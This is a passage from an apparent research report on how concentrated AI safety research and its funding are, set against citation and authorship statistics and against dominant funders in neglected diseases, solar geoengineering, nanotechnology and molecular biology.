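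Part of Chu and Evans's increase may also be mechanical. If every paper in the bottom half had exactly one citation, the average was only about 1.1 citations at the smallest size and up to 2.5 at the largest. When nearly every cited paper has a single citation, no paper can have many more than the rest. The top papers' share could therefore rise as citations become more plentiful, even if researchers' habits stay the same.

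As AI safety grows, it may therefore look more concentrated if uncited papers are left out and less concentrated if they are included. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks the citation Gini for computer science using only papers cited in the year in question, so its results would not be comparable with a Gini for all AI safety papers.

### AI research as a whole

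ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. The Chinese Academy of Sciences produced the most, nearly 20,000, or about 1.7%. Carnegie Mellon produced the most AI safety articles under ETO's definition, about 1.1% of those from 2019 to 2024.

The difference in corpus size explains almost none of this gap. In a random sample of 56,000 of the 1.2 million articles, as many as the safety corpus contains, the Academy's share would nearly always be between 1.5% and 1.8%. In a sample of 1,000 it could easily be as low as 1% or as high as 2.5%, and a sample of nine would usually contain none of the Academy's articles.

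The comparison has other weaknesses. ETO counts the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of more than 100 institutes, as one organization. The safety figures also come from a later edition, after ETO changed how it matches authors to organizations. The comparison is therefore too weak to establish that AI safety is less concentrated than AI research in general, but nothing here suggests that it is more concentrated.

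The country figures are a better match because both cover 2017–2022 and come from the same database. American authors appeared on 40% of safety articles and 18% of all AI articles. A few rich countries often lead at first in a new subject, and the American share of safety articles has since fallen, partly because of the change in method. But even among the most cited tenth of AI articles, the American share was 36%, below the 40% for all safety articles.

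None of this applies directly to the narrow definition of AI safety, under which Google DeepMind appears on about 5% of papers. The right baseline would be its share of all papers at the same conferences, but the tracker's builders searched the full text of only the safety papers to identify organizations. If DeepMind also appears on 5% of the other papers, its share of safety papers just reflects its size in machine learning.

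### AI safety beside other fields

Only the first two comparisons in the table tell us much about whether AI safety is unusual.

| Measure | AI safety | Other fields | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with American authors, 2017–2022 | 40% | All AI research: 18% | Yes |
| Largest organization's share of articles | 1.1% (2019–2024) | All AI research: 1.7% (2017–2022) | Mostly; the years and the matching of authors to organizations differ |
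| Authors with only one paper | 78% (safety and ethics) | A typical scientific specialty: about 60% | No; AI safety is younger and growing faster |
| Gini for papers per author | At least 0.28 (safety and ethics) | Statistics: 0.51; AI-assisted mathematics: 0.45 | No; the first is only a lower limit, and the periods differ |
| Authors in the largest connected group | Over 95% (hand-picked papers) | Synthetic biology: 51% | No; one corpus is a canon and the other a broad search |
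| Role of a small core | 46 people on 58% of chains between safety and ethics | Synthetic biology: 30 people on 77 of the 100 most cited articles | No; these are different measures |
| Leaders' share of citations | Google DeepMind: 35% of the total for eleven institutions | The top 1% of scientists: 21% of all citations | No; one is an organization and the other a group of individuals |

Raimbault and colleagues found that synthetic biology was close to the 60% for a typical specialty, a figure they cite from the sociologist Diana Crane.

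### How to make a matched comparison

The conference tracker behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* already has most of the data for a matched comparison, because its 53,466 papers that are not about safety could supply the baselines. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the baselines before calculating anything.** Good candidates are topics that took off at about the same time, such as image-generating diffusion models. Twenty would be much better than three. If AI safety were no different from the rest, it would have a 1-in-21 chance of being the most concentrated of 21 topics, but a 1-in-4 chance of being the most concentrated of four.
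2. **Sort the papers in the same way.** The same model should read the titles and abstracts for every topic, and people should check a sample of its decisions. A loose definition of one topic would bring in outsiders and make it look less concentrated.
3. **Line the topics up by age.** Each topic's first year could be the first in which it had at least 25 papers, which for AI safety would be 2020.
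4. **Identify every organization.** The tracker's list of safety organizations is no use for other topics, so the researcher would need the affiliations of all authors, with one rule for mergers and subsidiaries. Fractional counting would make each topic's shares add up to 100%.
5. **Equalize the sizes.** For each year of age, find the topic with the fewest papers and draw that many from all the others, perhaps 1,000 times. Report the top-ten share and the HHI.
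6. **Give citations equal time.** Count only those from the first two years after publication, then use Kim and colleagues' two rounds of sampling. Report the results with and without each topic's most cited paper. Kim and colleagues themselves left out one exceptional paper from mathematics and computer science.
7. **Compare authors and networks without sampling.** Use all of each topic's papers up to the point where it had a given number of authors, such as 2,000.

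These baselines would all come from machine learning, so they could show whether AI safety differs from neighboring topics but not whether machine learning itself is unusual. Testing that would require a topic outside AI, ideally one with equally close ties to industry.

The Columbia students face the same choice, since they plan to compare AI safety with either research on AI capabilities or another technology with close industry ties, such as blockchain mechanism design. A comparison with capabilities research would show whether the labs are more insular, or people with several affiliations more central, in safety than in the labs' other work. Blockchain would instead test whether the same pattern appears in an industry with different companies and people. Language-model research would be convenient for the capabilities comparison. It is young, and *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and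 Profits* (2025) describes universities as increasingly prominent in it alongside companies.

Whichever field the students choose, they would have to pick its papers by hand, as they did for AI safety. Comparing their 200 chosen papers with thousands from a database would make AI safety look more tightly connected, and its leading researchers more central, because of how they had chosen the papers. They could instead build a broad corpus for both fields, which would take more work but depend less on their judgment about who is prominent.

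## Dominant funders in other young sciences

One donor often supplies most of a field's philanthropic money. Bill Gates gave about three quarters of the philanthropic funding for early solar geoengineering research, and his foundation gave 83% of that for neglected disease research in 2023. But governments paid for most of the work in both fields, so these contributions made up less than a fifth of all funding in each. Coefficient Giving appears to have supplied a much larger share of all AI safety funding, about half in 2025 by rough estimates.

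| Field and funder | Years | Share of philanthropy | Share of all funding | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety: Coefficient Giving | 2025 (papers: 2019–2026) | 72% | About half | 5% |
| Neglected diseases: Gates Foundation | 2023 | 83% | 19% | No figure |
| Solar geoengineering: Bill Gates | Projects begun 2008–2016 | About 76% | About 18% | No figure |
| Solar geoengineering: Simons Foundation, the largest donor | To the end of 2025 | 20% | 8% | No figure |
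| Nanotechnology: National Natural Science Foundation of China | August 2008–July 2009 | None (a public agency) | No figure | 11% |
| Molecular biology: Rockefeller Foundation | 1930s and 1940s | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Coefficient Giving's share of all funding would be as low as 19% only if frontier labs, governments and universities spent about $1.6 billion on AI safety in 2025. That is more than five times the rough estimates for labs and governments combined. Spending that high can't be ruled out, because nobody outside the labs knows what their safety teams spend on computing.

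### Neglected diseases: a lead that lasted

Neglected diseases, such as malaria and sleeping sickness, mostly affect poor countries, so drug companies have little commercial reason to work on them. The annual G-FINDER survey has tracked spending on new drugs, vaccines and other products for these diseases since 2007. According to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), the Gates Foundation gave $775 million in 2023, out of $929 million from all philanthropies and $4.17 billion from all sources. Wellcome, a British charity, came second among philanthropies with about $109 million. The effective number of philanthropic funders was about 1.4, even lower than the 1.8 for AI safety in 2025.

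The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was the largest funder of any kind, with $1.83 billion, or 44% of the total. The NIH also led in malaria research, with 29% to the foundation's 26%.

The foundation has been the top philanthropic funder in every year of the survey. The first survey, *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (Moran, Guzman and colleagues, 2009), found that the foundation and the NIH together gave $1.51 billion in 2007. The whole US government, including the NIH, gave $1.25 billion, so the foundation must have given at least $260 million, or about half of all philanthropy for these diseases that year.

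Moran and colleagues hoped that more governments would contribute, and wrote that philanthropists should support wealthy governments' efforts rather than replace them. Governments' share of funding instead fell from 69% in 2007 to 63% in 2023, the lowest on record. The number of funders giving at least $10 million a year for malaria research fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023.

Other donors have not always filled the gap when the foundation changed its priorities. Its support for research on neglected tropical diseases, a group that excludes malaria, was 54% lower in 2020 than in 2016, according to DNDi, a nonprofit that develops treatments for them. Total philanthropic funding for these diseases was 38% lower. The foundation also plans to close by 2045, according to Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025*.

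Malaria research is more than a century old, so it is an imperfect comparison for AI safety. The Gates Foundation also pays for the survey, and Open Philanthropy has given general support to the organization that runs it. These ties probably haven't distorted the shares much, since Moran and colleagues checked funders' figures against what recipients reported.

### Solar geoengineering: a lead that faded

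Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The field is young, small and controversial, which makes it a closer match for AI safety.

Harvard (2019) published a list of solar geoengineering projects from 2008 to 2018 with their budgets and funders. Philanthropies gave about $10.5 million to projects that began before 2017, and $8.0 million of that came from a fund financed by Bill Gates. All the projects together had roughly $45 million, most of it from governments. These figures are approximate. They cover whole project budgets, including money spent after 2016, and the Gates figure uses an estimate by David Keith, one of the list's compilers, that about 70% of the fund's money went to solar geoengineering.

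People sometimes confuse a share of philanthropy with a share of all funding. Governments paid for about three quarters of the early solar geoengineering work on Harvard's list, but the German Environment Agency's *The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)* (2018) describes early funding as mainly philanthropic and concentrated among a few actors, mostly in the United States. That description may come from looking at American projects, since Necheles, Burns and colleagues found in *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018* that philanthropy provided more than government in the United States but less in Europe and Asia.

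Gates lost his lead because other donors arrived. A Harvard research program that began in 2017 raised $16.2 million from 23 listed donors, including Gates. By the end of 2025, total funding for work on solar geoengineering had reached $267 million, including $102 million from philanthropies, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026). Gates had given $9.7 million, less than 10% of the philanthropic money. The Simons Foundation had given the most, about $20.6 million, and Coefficient Giving was also among the top three.

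The field could become dependent on a few donors again. Philanthropies have committed another $101 million from 2026 onward, 63% of it from two foundations, Simons and Quadrature. Funder rankings change quickly, though. SRM360's previous edition listed $24.2 million in past and promised money from Quadrature, less than half the current figure of $50 million.

Philanthropy's share of funding can also fall without any donor giving less. The Canary (2025) reported that it was 48% at the end of 2024. A year later it was 38%, although philanthropies had given more in the meantime. The main cause was one company, Stardust Solutions, which raised about $60 million from investors in 2025. Similarly, if a frontier AI lab spent heavily on safety research, Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding could fall while independent researchers relied on it as much as before.

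Private donors seem to matter more for some activities than for others. Sanborn and Sapinski (2026), in *Who Funds and Who Pays*, found that private sources made nearly all payments to groups that promote awareness of solar geoengineering or advocate for it, but that only government agencies paid for outdoor experiments and for research on governance and ethics. AI safety's small nonprofits and policy groups likewise depend more on philanthropy than the field as a whole does.

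Sanborn and Sapinski's dollar totals are less reliable, because fewer than half of the payments they found had a known value. (Their publisher, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, wants funding for solar geoengineering to stop.) They attribute more than $55 million in 2025 alone to ARIA, a British government agency. SRM360 places $49.3 million of British government money in 2026 and later, presumably because it counts grants when the money is due rather than when the funder announces them. Yearly totals for Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants also depend on which date is used.

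### Nanotechnology: public agencies and credits in papers

Nanotechnology, the study and engineering of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometers, had no dominant philanthropist. Its boom began with a US government initiative in 2000, and more than 60 countries had national programs within a decade. US federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $464 million in 2001 to nearly $1.8 billion in 2010.

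Shapira and Wang's *Follow the money* counted the funders credited in more than 91,500 nanotechnology papers from August 2008 to July 2009. About 61,300 papers named at least one funder. The National Natural Science Foundation of China came first with 10,200 papers, 16.7% of those that named a funder and 11% of the total. The US National Science Foundation had 6,700, or 7% of the total. The ten leading funders were all public bodies.

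By this measure, Coefficient Giving's 5% share of AI safety papers is low for a leading funder. It may not be the leading one, because the conference tracker's published counts cover only three philanthropies. The Chinese and American science foundations could each have more than Coefficient Giving's 120 credits.

Shapira and Wang also report that the top ten funders supported 69% of the papers with a named funder. That is almost exactly the sum of the ten individual percentages, so they probably counted a paper twice if two of the ten funded it. Such papers must be common, since Wang and Shapira (2015), in *Is There a Relationship between Research Sponsorship and Publication Impact?*, found that 42% of nearly the same set of papers credited more than one funder and only 25% credited exactly one. The share of papers supported by at least one of the top ten is therefore likely to be well below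 69%.

In nanotechnology, too, a funder's share of papers is a poor guide to its share of spending. Companies spent $8.6 billion on nanotechnology in 2008, slightly more than the $8.4 billion from governments, but no company is among the ten most credited funders. China's science foundation was credited on one and a half times as many papers as its American counterpart, even though the United States spent more on the field overall. Shapira and Wang attribute China's high output partly to lower personnel costs. Some money never leads to a paper. *Funding Acknowledgement Analysis* (Wang and Shapira, 2011) gives the examples of equipment, student training, and work that companies or defense agencies keep confidential.

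Shapira and Wang also found that funders who spread their grants across more institutions tended to have more papers that other researchers cited early. They suggest that competition between institutions may lead to better choices of projects. Differences between countries might also explain the result. The finding bears on whether concentrated funding harms research, but it concerns how widely each funder spreads its money, so a field with a single donor could score well on this measure if that donor funded many institutions.

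### Molecular biology: how much credit the patron deserves

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology is a well-known case of a funder building a new science. Warren Weaver, who directed the foundation's natural sciences division from 1932, paid for biologists to use tools from physics and chemistry, such as X-ray crystallography and the ultracentrifuge. He coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938.

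No percentage is available to compare with Coefficient Giving's, but Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, explains why the big foundations mattered so much. Before the Second World War, government and industry spent more on science than the foundations did, but they designed and carried out the research themselves. University scientists who wanted outside money had to go to the foundations. AI safety is divided similarly: the frontier labs mainly pay their own staff, while philanthropies support people elsewhere. Of the four cases, this one is the most like AI safety in how researchers depend on their patron, but it also has the weakest numbers.

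Weaver had unusual influence over what scientists studied. In the 1920s, Rockefeller officers had mostly given universities money for buildings and endowments, partly because they feared that choosing projects would look like dictating the course of science. One Rockefeller board granted $16 million for the natural sciences from 1923 to 1929, but only 1.6% went directly to research. Weaver instead drew up a plan, devised research projects to fit it and found scientists to carry them out. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers now work similarly when they design a project and recruit a founder for it.

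The foundation also chose a narrow field because American universities had outgrown its fixed endowment by the mid-1920s, so it could remain influential only by concentrating on fewer subjects. This suggests one reason young fields so often have a dominant funder. A donor with limited money who wants to make a difference will look for a subject that hardly anyone else supports.

Historians disagree about how much the foundation achieved. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a network of donors, credits it with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* describes a dispute over whether the foundation and Weaver have received too much credit, and whether their policies concentrated power unfairly and failed to sustain promising lines of research. Pnina Abir-Am, a leading critic, argues that the foundation sped up the move toward molecular explanations in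 biology but did not directly create molecular biology. *The Centrality of the Rockefeller Foundation in the Development of Molecular Biology* (García Deister, 2011) extends Abir-Am's argument to the operon model, a 1960s account of how bacteria switch genes on and off.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as molecular biology. Weaver chose and paid for a good deal of the 1930s work that used physical methods to study living things, but he contributed less directly to the work on genes that made the field famous in the 1950s and 1960s. Even Abir-Am accepts that the foundation changed the pace of research, so the narrower claim that a dominant patron can influence a field seems justified.

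According to Kohler, the foundation shifted its emphasis to agricultural science from 1950. He adds that the government agencies that later became major funders were far larger, and that peer review left their officers less discretion than Weaver had. A field can therefore replace one very large funder with another and still have more people deciding what to support than before.

### Whether a patron's dominance fades

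Solar geoengineering started with one dominant patron who then lost the lead, and molecular biology probably did too. In neglected diseases the lead has lasted at least 17 years, and nanotechnology never had a dominant donor. These cases therefore don't show that young fields normally start with a dominant patron who later loses the lead.

A large funder's share falls only when everyone else's giving grows faster. Gates seems to have added less than $2 million for solar geoengineering after his early grants, so newcomers easily overtook him. In neglected diseases, the Gates Foundation's share rose in 2023, when it gave about $125 million more than the year before and public funding fell by $103 million. Coefficient Giving expects to more than double its AI safety grants in 2026. Its share of philanthropy will probably still fall, but only because other donors are forecast to give a total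 of about five times what they gave in 2025. If their giving grows more slowly than forecast, Coefficient Giving's share could rise, as the Gates Foundation's did in neglected diseases.

Dominant funders probably lose their dominance less often than the historical record suggests, because historians mostly write about fields that succeeded. Suppose 20 new fields each start with one dominant patron. In five of them other funders join and the field flourishes, while in the other 15 the patron remains alone until it gives up. If historians write about all five successes and one of the failures, dominance will seem to fade in five of six fields, when it actually faded in five of 20.

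One of the forgotten attempts was at the Rockefeller Foundation itself, where an officer named Edwin Embree started a program in "human biology" in the mid-1920s. It covered human genetics, brain research and the study of race. It made a large grant for work on mammalian genetics and racial hybrids, and also paid for marine laboratories. The foundation reorganized in 1928 and ended the program, partly because its subjects were controversial and partly because the new leadership didn't want programs built around a specific problem. Weaver's program, the one people cite as a model, began there a few years later.

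G-FINDER is less prone to this bias because it tracks a list of diseases whether or not research on them does well. It still includes trachoma, an eye infection whose research funding averaged $2.6 million a year in the decade before 2021 and fell to zero in 2023. So the patron stayed dominant in the case best protected against this bias. This is only one case, from an old field, but it is a reason not to assume that Coefficient Giving's lead will disappear by itself.

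A fairer test would start with lists of all the programs that large foundations launched in a given period, including forgotten ones. Researchers could then record the founding foundation's share of each field's funding every five years, and whether the field survived.
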